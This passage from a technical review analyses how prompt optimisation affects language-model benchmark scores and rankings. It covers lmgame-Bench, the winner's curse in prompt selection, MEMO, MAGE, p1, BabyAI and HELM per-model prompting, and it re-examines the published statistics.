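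The next table converts all the gaps. The figures are approximate because they use the logarithm of each average, while the leaderboard averages the logarithms of individual game results.

| Model | Gap, hand-written prompts | Gap, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.7 | 1.7 |

With the hand-written prompts, all three models scored 15 to 20% more points on template 1 than on template 2. If that difference is real, it is almost entirely a prompt effect shared by the models, which would cancel out when they all use the same prompt. The evidence for it is weak, because three models would all favour the same template by chance one time in four. With the optimised prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on template 1 and the other two models did better on template 2.

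A gap of 2.7 is small compared with the noise in single games, but it could matter near the top of the leaderboard. With the harness, o4-mini scored 120.6, Grok 3 mini 118.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 117.3. If o4-mini alone had played with a prompt that lowered its score by 2.7 points, it would have fallen behind Grok 3 mini. With only three games per model, a drop of that size could easily occur by chance. The standard deviation of o4-mini's leaderboard games was 4.9, so the standard error of its average was 2.8.

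Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show how much two small samples can differ. Its leaderboard score with the harness is 108.2, or about 1,800 points. In the prompt test, its averages ranged from 2,235 to 2,928 points, or 111.3 to 115.2 on the leaderboard's scale. Even the lowest average is 3.1 above the leaderboard score, a larger difference than between the model's two hand-written prompts.

Because the scale is logarithmic, the raw points also need an exact definition. *lmgame-Bench* counts a merge of two 2s as 4 points, as the original game does, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as worth 2. Halving the points for every merge would lower all their scores by exactly 10, but the two papers report identical scores, so the difference is probably a mistake in the description.

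### The table after peer review

The 36 games date from 2025, and the designers have kept the claims based on them. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *lmgame-Bench*, they still credit prompt standardisation with making the benchmark more robust. A published summary of the conference paper repeats both the claim about one standard deviation and the reduction of 33.8% to 63.5%. The designers' conference slides contain no results on prompt optimisation.

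Other results did change. In 2025, o3's score of 16 in the courtroom game Ace Attorney came from a single run. In the summary of the conference version, the score is 11.3, which suggests that the designers added runs. New games with the four 2048 prompts would almost certainly have changed the percentages too, so the claimed reduction is probably still based on the original three games per prompt and model.

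## Running the prompt optimiser more than once

lmgame-Bench optimised each of its prompts for the game 2048 once. An optimiser makes many random choices, so a second run from the same starting prompt usually produces a different prompt. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), for example, optimised the prompt of a small phone assistant that had to call a taxi-booking function whenever a user asked for transport. Five runs produced differently worded prompts, and with these the assistant chose the right function for 90% to 100% of 20 requests, compared with 5% before optimisation. On harder tasks the score can vary more between runs, and a model's result then depends partly on which run the evaluator happened to use.

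### Where the randomness comes from

Most optimisers test candidate prompts on random batches of training tasks. The optimiser model samples its proposals, so it can write different ones from the same information. The target model's scores are also noisy. These effects build up, as an agent's early choices do, because the optimiser bases later proposals on the prompts it has kept.

Fixing the seed removes only some of the variation between runs. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) fixed the model's sampling seed, but rounding and batching on the server could still change the output.

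To measure the variance between optimisation runs, an evaluator has to repeat the whole search and test each resulting prompt on new tasks. Testing one optimised prompt many times measures only that prompt's run-to-run variance. *SEPO* (2026) runs three searches for every result and tests the chosen prompts at temperature zero, so its reported standard deviations mostly reflect differences between searches.

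Scores can vary little from one optimiser run to the next. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) ran two optimisers, MIPROv2 and SIMBA, with three seeds each, and reports that scores varied by less than 2% in most settings.

### Choosing the luckiest prompt

Suppose an optimiser has written five prompts, and the target model would solve 60% of all possible tasks with any of them. The optimiser tests each prompt on a separate random sample of 100 tasks, so the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt's expected score is about 65.7%. Its score will be too high unless all five prompts score below 60%, which happens about once in 32 searches. If the optimiser tests the same five prompts again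 on new tasks, it has a four in five chance of choosing a different one, with a similarly inflated score, even though that prompt is no better than the first.

If the prompts really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest, which can be written as:

expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

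Here e is the standard error of each candidate's score, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. κ is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.77 for sixteen. With five equally good prompts, s is zero and the overstatement is 1.16e. If s instead equals e, the overstatement falls to 0.82e, and the winner's true score is above the candidates' average by the same amount. Only errors that differ between candidates count towards e, because an easy batch shared by all candidates raises every score and doesn't affect the choice.

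Hu and Tang also tested an optimiser that repeatedly selects prompts using the same questions. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the program kept the best version if it beat the current one. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection questions, the final prompt's score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 new ones. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set made the measured gain more accurate on both tasks in this comparison, question classification and school mathematics, but it led to better final prompts only on question classification.

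The same bias appears in GEPA, an optimiser in which a model reads records of failed attempts and rewrites the prompt to fix the errors. GEPA keeps several candidate prompts that do well on different tasks. Hu and Tang found that, with 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points. The overstatement reached 7 points for MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

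In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in their own optimiser. The validation score of the prompt it returns is biased upwards because it is the highest score found in the search. A score on separate test questions does not have this bias.

Part of a gain measured on validation tasks can still carry over to new tasks. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Scores run from 0 to 1. On 24 validation tasks, the best prompt raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 tasks about new topics, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079. Three optimisation runs each produced a significant gain on new topics, and the average was 0.107.

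Lumer and colleagues attribute this winning prompt's shortfall to choosing among candidates on a small sample with a noisy judge, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the prompt was a list of answers to training questions, but the list earned no extra reward even on those questions.

### How MEMO chooses a prompt

Games make this selection harder, because each test of a prompt takes many turns and luck can decide the result. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser for two-player text games that is meant to give more consistent results. In each of five rounds, or generations, it tests eight candidate prompts. The model plays 50 games with each candidate against a copy of itself using the default prompt, so a full search takes 2,000 games.

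A candidate that wins three games out of three may just be lucky. MEMO therefore rates the candidates with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players that estimates a candidate's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. It selects by the score:

S = μ − σ

For example, a candidate with an estimated skill of 27 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 23, so it ranks below one with a skill of 26 and an uncertainty of 1.5, which scores 24.5. Subtracting the uncertainty keeps a new prompt with a short winning streak from displacing a well-tested one. It has less effect among new candidates, which have all played 50 games and should have similar uncertainties. Subtracting nearly the same number from every estimate barely changes their order, so the luckiest candidate still ranks first.

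MEMO's other main feature is its memory bank. After each generation, a model reviews some finished games and writes down lessons from them. In a trading game, one lesson was that opponents value resources differently, so it helps to find out their preferences before making an offer. The model adds a new lesson to the bank if it is original, merges it with an existing one if the two are similar, and deletes both if they contradict each other. Three quarters of the candidates receive a sample of these lessons in their prompts, and the optimiser also uses the bank to write new candidates.

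Finally, MEMO starts 40% of its games from positions saved in earlier games, favouring rare ones. This tests candidates in situations that a fresh game might not reach.

### Win rates and their spread

The researchers compared MEMO with MIPRO, GEPA and TextGrad, in which a model criticises the prompt after reading some games and then revises it. They ran each optimiser three times on five games: Simple Negotiation (trading resources), Two Dollar (splitting two dollars), Kuhn Poker (poker with three cards), Briscola (an Italian card game) and Simple Tak (connecting opposite edges of a board). They tested each resulting prompt in 50 games against each of three other models.

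For GPT-4o-mini, the average win rates and the published "relative standard errors" were:

| Method | Win rate | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| TextGrad | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| MIPRO | 36.7% | 12.4% |
| GEPA | 32.0% | 11.3% |
| MEMO | 49.5% | 6.4% |

MEMO's higher win rate is convincing. Averaged over the five games, its three runs scored 51.3%, 50.8% and 46.3%, while the best run of any other optimiser scored 40.7%. But the comparison doesn't show which part of MEMO accounts for the improvement. MEMO judged its candidates by complete games, whereas the researchers had MIPRO and GEPA judge single moves, giving credit for repeating a move from a won game or avoiding one from a lost game. That scoring penalises good moves in games that the player lost for other reasons.

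The claim about stability depends on how the spread is calculated. Xie and colleagues define the relative standard error as the standard deviation of the runs' overall win rates divided by their mean. Their published figures for the four optimisers follow a different formula, which can be recovered from the results of the individual runs. For each game, it is:

relative standard error = standard deviation / (√3 × mean)

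The published figure is the average of this ratio over the five games. The ratio becomes very large when a win rate is close to zero. With the default prompt, GPT-4o-mini won 0.3% of its Briscola games. If only one of three runs contains any wins, the ratio is always 100%, whether that run has one win or fifty, and that game alone would add 20 points to the average.

Briscola also accounts for most of the difference between the optimisers. TextGrad's three prompts won 1.3%, 2.0% and 18.0% of their games, and MIPRO's won 23.3%, 32.7% and 3.3%. The next table shows the spread recalculated in three ways.

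| Method | Published formula, without Briscola | Published formula, chance in the games alone | Defined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 3.9% | 8% | 2.7% |
| MIPRO | 4.5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| GEPA | 5.5% | 10% | 7.1% |
| MEMO | 4.7% | 5% | 5.6% |

Without Briscola, the four optimisers are almost equally steady, and MEMO is third. The middle column covers all five games and gives the approximate spread expected if every optimisation run produced an equally good prompt. Even then, the measured win rate of a prompt with a true win rate p would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/150) over 150 games. For MEMO and GEPA, this chance variation is almost as large as the published spread.

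TextGrad is the steadiest under the formula that the researchers define, but that result is fragile too. Each game had its own optimisation runs, so combining the first Briscola run with the first poker run is arbitrary. Three runs are also too few to rank the methods. If results are normally distributed, two standard deviations differ significantly only when one is more than six times the other, and the largest here is about four times the smallest.

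Some individual results do vary between optimisation runs by more than chance in the games would explain. In Briscola, MIPRO's results had a standard deviation of 15 points, where chance would give about 3. In Two Dollar, MEMO's prompts won 46.0%, 62.7% and 48.7% of games, a standard deviation of 9 points where chance would give 4. MEMO seems to find better prompts on average, but a second search can still give a noticeably different result.

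MEMO's settings, like its prompts, can be chosen by luck. In tuning tests on Two Dollar, the win rate was 52.4% when half the candidates received lessons, 61.1% when three quarters did and 46.0% when all did. These differences are no larger than those between the three runs with identical settings, although the tuning tests may have used a different opponent.

The default prompt's 44.9% is harder to explain. No optimisation took place, so its runs should differ only through chance in the games. With the optimisers' formula, Briscola can add at most 20 points. The other four games would then need an average ratio of 31%, but chance would give about 7%. If the researchers did not divide by √3 for this row, Briscola could add up to 35 points and chance in the other games about 10, for a total close to 44.9%. The figure comparable with the optimisers' would then be about 26%, most of it from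 Briscola, which the model almost never won.

Xie and colleagues say in the text that MEMO reduced the spread sevenfold, from 43.3% to 6.4%, but their table gives 44.9% for the default prompt. The 43.3% may be the table's figure for a reinforcement-learning method, which changes a model's weights, applied to Qwen2.5-7B, rather than a misprint. Taking the standard deviation between the three opponents and leaving out √3 reproduces that figure, so it measures how much the opponents differed in difficulty and can't be compared with the spread between MEMO's runs.

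The researchers attribute MEMO's stability to its memory bank, but when they removed parts of the system, they reported only average win rates. On three of the games, the average was 41.6% without memory and 50.2% with it, which supports the claim that memory improves performance. Testing whether it also makes results more stable would require repeated searches with and without the memory bank.

### Poker rankings under five prompts

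Xie and colleagues also give a reason for optimising prompts at all, which is that model rankings can depend on the prompt. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play Kuhn Poker against one another with five prompts, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. The values varied widely, and some were negative, which means that most pairs of models changed places between the two prompts being compared.

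The five prompts differ a great deal in style, although the researchers call them "nearly equivalent" and say that they differ only in minor wording. One describes a gladiatorial arena and calls for "total psychological domination", while another describes a relaxed game night with "no pressure". These styles might encourage different amounts of betting and bluffing.

The prompts also contain different information about the rules. Only the game-night version states that two players can't hold the same card. A player who knows this and holds the king also knows that no opponent can beat or tie it. This version is not a simple rewording of the others, because Messing requires reworded prompts to keep the same task and content.

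Chance may also explain some of the reversals. The appendix doesn't give the number of games for each pair of models, and a three-round card game depends heavily on the deal. A second tournament with the same prompt would show how much the ranking changes by chance. Without that comparison, the negative values show that the rankings were unstable, but not that the prompts caused the instability.

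### When optimisation has something to find

An optimiser can improve a score reliably only if the differences between prompts are large enough to see through the noise. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the two. They consider N prompts, each tested on K questions with M answers per question. If p is the chance of a correct answer for a given prompt and question, then:

expected variance of measured scores = (N − 1)/N × average of p(1 − p)/(KM) + variance of the prompts' true scores

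The variance in measured scores combines noise from the model's answers with the prompt variance that the optimiser is looking for. Suppose the true scores of many prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly. With one answer per question, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Its variance is about 21 times the prompt variance, so the best score will usually belong to a lucky prompt. The two variances would be equal at 625 answers per prompt.

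The researchers measured prompt variance and noise for a small Qwen model, using 16 prompts and 128 answers to each question. Prompt variance was much larger than the noise on IFBench, which tests whether models obey exact instructions about, for example, format and word choice. It was smaller than the noise on AIME, a mathematics competition. Optimisation with reinforcement learning then improved the model's results on IFBench but not on AIME, and GEPA showed the same pattern.

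Adding questions reduces the noise, but it can also reduce the prompt variance, because a prompt's effects on different questions can cancel out. For example, a prompt that asks for careful checking may help with one mathematics problem and make the model run out of space on another. If the effects on different questions are unrelated, both variances shrink in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of questions, and the ratio of prompt variance to noise variance stays constant. Gao and colleagues found a constant ratio on IFBench with a fixed number of answers per question. On AIME the ratio fell, which implies that prompts that helped with some problems tended to hurt on others.

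The p1 method selects the few training questions on which the prompts differ most. Training on two of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%, while training on all 30 gave 47.2%. Another pair gave 50.1%, and training on a single problem gave 47.8% or 45.0%, depending on the problem. The best pair also helped on AIME 2026 and two other competitions, but for an even smaller Qwen model it added only 1.3 points on AIME 2025.

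On IFBench, using fewer questions made the result worse. Training on all 64 questions gave 39.5%, compared with 35.4% for a single question and 35.0% without optimisation. A small set gives a clearer signal, but the prompt may fit only that set. The published table gives one result for each set of questions, so it doesn't show how much the 54.0% would change in a second search on the same pair.

Low prompt variance leaves the optimiser little to improve. An evaluator comparing models may still welcome it, because the choice of prompt then has little effect on the score. The estimated prompt variance in the 2048 test was zero, either because the prompt may have had little effect or because there may have been too few games to detect the variance.

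### More candidates and more spread in MAGE

Singh argues that combining several sources of feedback in an optimiser can raise both the average and the variance of its performance. MAGE extends GEPA with a memory of earlier prompts, joint selection for accuracy, brevity and safety, and a judge that is adjusted during the search. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini on arithmetic word problems, with 30 training questions and 50 test questions.

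| Method | Repetitions | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 5 | 62.4% | 2.7 |
| Hand-written reasoning prompt | 5 | 70.0% | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 5 | 34.0% | 7.0 |
| MAGE, all components | 5 | 46.4% | 7.3 |
| MAGE, new selection only, 3 candidates | 5 | 39.3% | 4.7 |
| MAGE, new selection only, 5 candidates | 3 | 55.6% | 17.5 |

The full system was more accurate than GEPA by 12.4 points, or 2.7 standard errors, with almost the same spread. Combining the components therefore didn't increase the variance in this comparison. Singh's evidence for an increase comes from the last two rows, where the optimiser used a single component and the number of candidates per round rose from three to five. He calls this a 3.7-fold increase in variance, but 3.7 is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the variance rose about 14-fold.

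An increase in spread that large would be unlikely if the true spread had stayed the same, though three runs give a very rough estimate. A larger spread is plausible because more candidates give an optimiser more chances to find a good prompt and more chances to choose one that scored well by luck. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The difference of 16.3 points between three and five candidates is only 1.6 standard errors because the five-candidate runs varied so much.

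The fixed prompts varied by less than 3 points when Singh repeated the test at temperature zero. Most of the 7-point spread for GEPA and MAGE must therefore come from differences between the optimised prompts. GEPA and MAGE differ by 12.4 points, but an estimate of that difference from one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

None of the optimised prompts in these experiments beat the starting prompt on average. Singh attributes this to overfitting, meaning the prompts suit the 30 training questions and fail on others. The training scores don't fit that explanation well. In the one GEPA run with published details, training accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, and an overfitted prompt should do much better than that on its training questions. The starting prompt scored 33.3% in training but 62.4% in the test, a difference too large to attribute to chance with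 these sample sizes. Perhaps the training questions were harder, or the optimiser graded answers differently from the final test.

On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the starting prompt already scored about 70%. GEPA and MAGE found the same prompt in one of three runs, and their standard deviations were only 3.1 and 4.7 points. Singh concludes that the variance grows only when the model has room to improve. This is a reasonable guess, based on three runs and 30 test questions.

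### One search, tested with six seeds

In the BabyAI tasks, an agent moves around a grid and follows instructions such as "put the green key next to the grey box". This instruction comes from PutNext, the hardest of the five task types that Fernandes and colleagues used. They report that an existing agent from the BALROG benchmark never succeeded at PutNext, while their own agent reached a success rate of up to 72.5% after optimisation.

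This comparison measures more than the effect of optimisation. Their agent uses one model call to describe the scene and another to choose the action. With a detailed hand-written prompt, it solved 8.3% of PutNext tasks before optimisation. Optimising the BALROG agent's prompt left its success rate close to zero. The fair measure of the optimiser's contribution is the rise from 8.3% to 72.5%, which is still very large.

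The researchers tested each prompt on 20 grids with six sampling seeds, which gives 120 attempts per prompt. A success rate of 72.5% therefore has a standard error of about 4 points. That error covers variation between attempts with the same prompt, but not variation between the prompts that different runs of the optimiser would find. The search used one sampling seed, and the researchers report no repeat with the same settings.

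They ran the search with eight settings. In each search, a model reads six attempts and proposes a change to the prompt. The new prompt first has to do better than the old one, on 20 attempts under strict selection or on just the six the model read under lenient selection. It then has to pass a second test on 20 fixed grids. The settings also specify how large the improvement must be. The table gives the final success rates on PutNext for searches that all started from the same detailed prompt.

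| Required improvement | Strict selection | Lenient selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 77.5% |
| 2 points | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| 5 points | 10.8% | 72.5% |
| 10 points | 8.3% | 63.3% |

The best result is 77.5%, higher than the 72.5% in the abstract, and the worst is no better than the starting prompt. All four lenient searches beat all four strict ones, which would happen by chance in one of 70 comparisons. Lenient selection may help on a task with rare successes because it lets more changes through to the second test. Within each column, though, every search used a different threshold, so the effect of the threshold can't be separated from luck.

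The search that ended at 8.3% also shows how selection can mislead. It accepted a single change, which had raised success on the 20 fixed grids from 5% to 30%, a gain of only five successes. Over the 120 new attempts, the changed prompt did exactly as well as the original.

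## Optimising the prompt for each model in HELM

lmgame-Bench gives every model the same optimised prompt. An evaluator could instead run the optimiser separately for each model, so that each one takes the test with a prompt that suits it. Two research teams tried this in 2025, and both found that it changed the order of the models.

### HELM's fixed prompts

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, built by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is an open-source harness with public leaderboards. Its developers prefer to give every model the same simple prompts. Mai and Liang (2024) explain why in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, using an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that included step-by-step reasoning, and compared this with GPT-4's score from an ordinary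 prompt with five solved examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% reported for GPT-4.

Mai and Liang then tested 25 models themselves, with the same five examples per subject. Some scores differed from the developers' own by up to 5 points. Mai and Liang still could not give every model identical text, because Claude 2 only accepted prompts in a particular dialogue format and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter."

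### Five ways to prompt six models

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used DSPy to write the prompts for HELM's benchmarks. The first version, from November 2025, covered four commercial models, and a later revision added two open ones. Only o3 Mini reasons by default before answering.

The seven benchmarks have between 308 and 1,000 test questions each. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The other four are medical: MedCalc-Bench asks for a value calculated from a patient's notes, Medec asks for errors in clinical text, and HeadQA and MedBullets contain exam questions. The researchers compared five prompting methods:

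- **HELM baseline:** HELM's instruction, with no solved examples and no request to reason.
- **Zero-Shot Predict:** the same instruction in DSPy's layout.
- **Zero-Shot CoT:** the same again, plus a request to reason step by step, known as chain of thought (CoT).
- **BFRS:** adds up to three solved examples. The model answers training questions, the program keeps its correct answers as possible examples, and a random search tries 16 sets of them.
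- **MIPROv2:** searches over instructions as well as examples, in 13 trials.

The baseline is only one of HELM's settings. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), for instance, already used chain of thought for competition mathematics.

The two optimisers took their examples from training questions and chose among prompts using separate validation questions, 100 for most benchmarks but only 35 for MMLU-Pro. HELM then graded the answers to the test questions, which the researchers say neither optimiser saw. Their published counts make this doubtful for two benchmarks. On MedBullets, the training and validation questions add up to 308, the same as the size of the test set. On GPQA, they add up to 448 and the test set has another 446, but the largest public version of GPQA has only 546 questions. Either the counts are wrong or the sets overlap. The main result doesn't depend on this, because Zero-Shot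 CoT uses no training questions and did about as well as the optimisers on both benchmarks.

### Where the higher scores came from

The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | HELM baseline | Zero-Shot Predict | Zero-Shot CoT | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
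| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

With each model's best method, the average rises by 6 points over the baseline. For the four commercial models alone, it rises by about 4 points, the figure given in the first version. The models rank in the same order on this overall average with all five methods, but their rankings changed on three of the seven individual benchmarks for the original four models and on five of the seven for all six.

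Most of the gain comes from asking for reasoning. Averaged over the models, DSPy's layout raised accuracy from 60.5% to 61.4%, the request to reason raised it to 66.2%, and the two optimisers averaged 66.3%. By Messing's standard, a prompt that asks for reasoning is not a rewording of one that doesn't, so the result shows little about the effect of wording. The baseline scores measure how well the models answer without being asked to reason, so calling them "underestimated" is debatable.

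On MedCalc-Bench, the same prompt tested the models under different conditions. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0%. Asking for reasoning raised Claude's score to 35.3% but barely changed o3 Mini's (34.2%), presumably because o3 Mini had been working through the calculations without being asked.

Aali and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the prompt. Their best evidence is a test on MedCalc-Bench that compared three prompts that asked for reasoning with three that didn't, using matched instructions and examples. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across each set of three prompts.

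| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.9 ± 1.0 | 26.8 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.7 ± 3.5 | 21.7 ± 1.0 |

A model that has to answer immediately may change its choice after a slight shift in probabilities, while one that works through a calculation can reach the same result from several starting points. That explanation is plausible, but three prompts give a poor estimate of spread, and neither fall is statistically significant on its own. One exception is Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro, which scored 68.5% with Zero-Shot CoT and 56.5% with MIPROv2, although both ask for reasoning. MIPROv2 chose that prompt using only 35 validation questions, so each candidate's score had a standard error of about 8 points.

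### What the standard deviation measures

In the first version, the researchers also reported that scores had a higher standard deviation with HELM's fixed prompts. This standard deviation measures the spread of a model's scores across the seven benchmarks, not the variation between repeated runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's baseline scores range from 21.0% on MedCalc-Bench to 91.2% on HeadQA, with a standard deviation of 22.6 points. With Zero-Shot CoT, the standard deviation falls to 18.8 points, mainly because the MedCalc-Bench score rises by 14 points, which doesn't make any of the scores more repeatable.

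The revised version applies the same measure to ranks. The standard deviation of Qwen3 4B's rank across benchmarks rises from 0 to 1.46 because the model came last on every benchmark with HELM's prompt but second on GSM8K with its best prompt.

Aali and colleagues ran every test once, at temperature zero, and used a single seed for each optimiser. Their ± figures are 95% intervals for the choice of questions, and they acknowledge that these leave out the variation between optimiser runs. The intervals for the overall averages are also too wide. For Claude's baseline, they published ±3.3, which is the average of the seven benchmarks' intervals, but the interval for an average of seven separate tests is about ±1.3.

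### Whether the reversals exceed the noise

The six models form 15 pairs, giving 105 comparisons over seven benchmarks. In 13 of these, the order of the two models reverses when each gets its best prompt instead of HELM's. The next table shows five of these reversals. A positive gap means the first model leads, and each ± combines the two models' published 95% intervals as if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

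| Benchmark | Models | Gap with HELM's prompt | Gap with best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.8 ± 4.1 | −2.2 ± 3.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 4B | 19.8 ± 4.3 | −0.1 ± 4.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0 ± 3.8 | −0.6 ± 4.2 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 2.9 ± 3.3 | −6.5 ± 3.0 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 4B | 3.8 ± 3.4 | −7.7 ± 2.9 |

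Of the thirteen reversals, only the last has a clear lead in both directions, and its first lead barely exceeds the interval. In seven others, only one of the two leads is clear, and in the remaining five, neither is. The "best" scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked each model's best method by its test score.

The evidence is much stronger for changes in the gaps between models than for reversals in their ranking. On MedCalc-Bench, the gap between o3 Mini and Claude moved by 13.6 points, with an interval of about ±5.7. This is a real interaction between prompt and model, even though the two models end up level. A leaderboard reader's main mistake would be to believe that o3 Mini was far ahead.

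All six models are now old. The highest MMLU-Pro score in the study is 80.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.38% on Vals AI's since-archived *MMLU Pro* leaderboard in September 2026. Newer models that reason by default may respond to a request for reasoning more like o3 Mini than like Qwen3 4B.

### The case for optimisation in industry

A company building a product around a model will adjust the prompt until it works. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimise the prompt for each candidate. They presented the work in the industry track of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Most of the team worked at the software company SAP, and one member, Mai, also co-authored the HELM and DSPy study.

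The study tested five anonymous models on three public datasets and five of SAP's own, which included questions about product documentation and data extraction from delivery notes. TextGrad rewrote the instructions for all eight datasets, and MIPRO also chose examples for the three public ones. GPT-4o was the optimiser model throughout. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimisation averaged only 0.23 with TextGrad and 0.36 with MIPRO.

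Much of this reordering could be noise. On GSM8K, Model B led Model D by 3.7 points before TextGrad and trailed by 3.3 afterwards. With 300 test questions, those gaps are 1.2 and about 1.5 standard errors. On OpenbookQA, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% after TextGrad, which is too close for their order to mean much. The researchers didn't repeat any search, and some test sets were small. The two datasets graded by a judge model had 61 and 74 questions.

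Two sets of results have further problems. For turning requests into database queries, SAP had only 56 samples, and the researchers tested on all of them, including the 47 used for training and the 7 used for validation. For MMLU, three of the four columns in the results table exactly repeat the GSM8K figures and contradict the text about which model came first.

The largest gains came from fixing the form of the answers. On the delivery notes, Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In an example from Sadjoli and colleagues, it filled in "null" instead of the requested data until the optimised prompt corrected this. On GSM8K, the grader took the last number in a response as the answer. When Model D correctly ended with "Therefore, Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", the grader took 10 as its answer and marked it wrong. But optimising with MIPRO lowered Model A's OpenbookQA score from 97.4%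 to 85.4%, which the researchers attribute to answers in a format that the grader didn't recognise.

These gains matter to a developer, who needs a model that returns usable data. The study therefore supports optimising prompts before choosing a model for a product. It gives less reason to optimise them for a general leaderboard, because a more tolerant grader would have fixed the GSM8K error without a prompt search.

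### Three meanings of a fair comparison

Giving every model the same prompt text takes little work, is easy to check and is hard to manipulate. This rule would have prevented Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, and it removes any prompt effect that the models share. It also works well enough when the models' scores are far apart. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, compared with a spread of 0.242 between the 15 models. Some models still shifted by as many as seven places in the ranking, because scores in the middle were close together.

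Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison neutral, because the prompt can suit one model better than another, as HELM's prompt suited o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench.

Scoring each model with the best prompt found for it, under an equal search budget, comes closest to measuring what the model can do in practice, because a competent user wouldn't keep a prompt that makes it fail. The resulting ranking can differ from the fixed-prompt ranking. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and a Muse model but overtook both after prompt optimisation.

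The prompt-search budget has to be equal for every model, because searching for better prompts for only one model gives it an advantage. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. A public leaderboard for these models lets developers supply their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings. Aali and colleagues make a similarly uneven comparison between Qwen3 4B, which scored 78.8% on an instruction-following test with an optimised prompt, and GPT-4o, whose score of 81.7% comes from HELM's leaderboard.

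But "equal" is hard to define. An equal number of trials costs more for a model that writes long answers, and an equal sum of money buys more trials for a cheap model. The optimiser may also suit some models better than others. GPT-4o wrote an MMLU prompt for Model E that didn't make clear which questions were examples, and Model E answered the examples too. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 75.3% to 68.7% with MIPROv2, but GPT-4o won by 73.2% to 69.5% with GEPA. Searches also vary from run to run, so scores under this rule partly reflect the optimiser and chance.

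Most users don't run an optimiser, and a model's average score over many prompts describes how it does with the range of prompts they might write. The average also depends less on any one wording. *Measured or Real?* (2026) follows this approach, giving every model the same 16 configurations, made from four instructions and four orders of the answer options. It also recommends stating the prompt setting with every ranking.

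It is hard to decide which prompts to include in the average. Averaged over all five methods in the HELM study, o3 Mini leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MedCalc-Bench by 34.1% to 29.1%, but Claude leads by 34.7% to 34.4% when only the three methods that ask for reasoning are included. Failing with a prompt that nobody would keep using can also lower a model's average.

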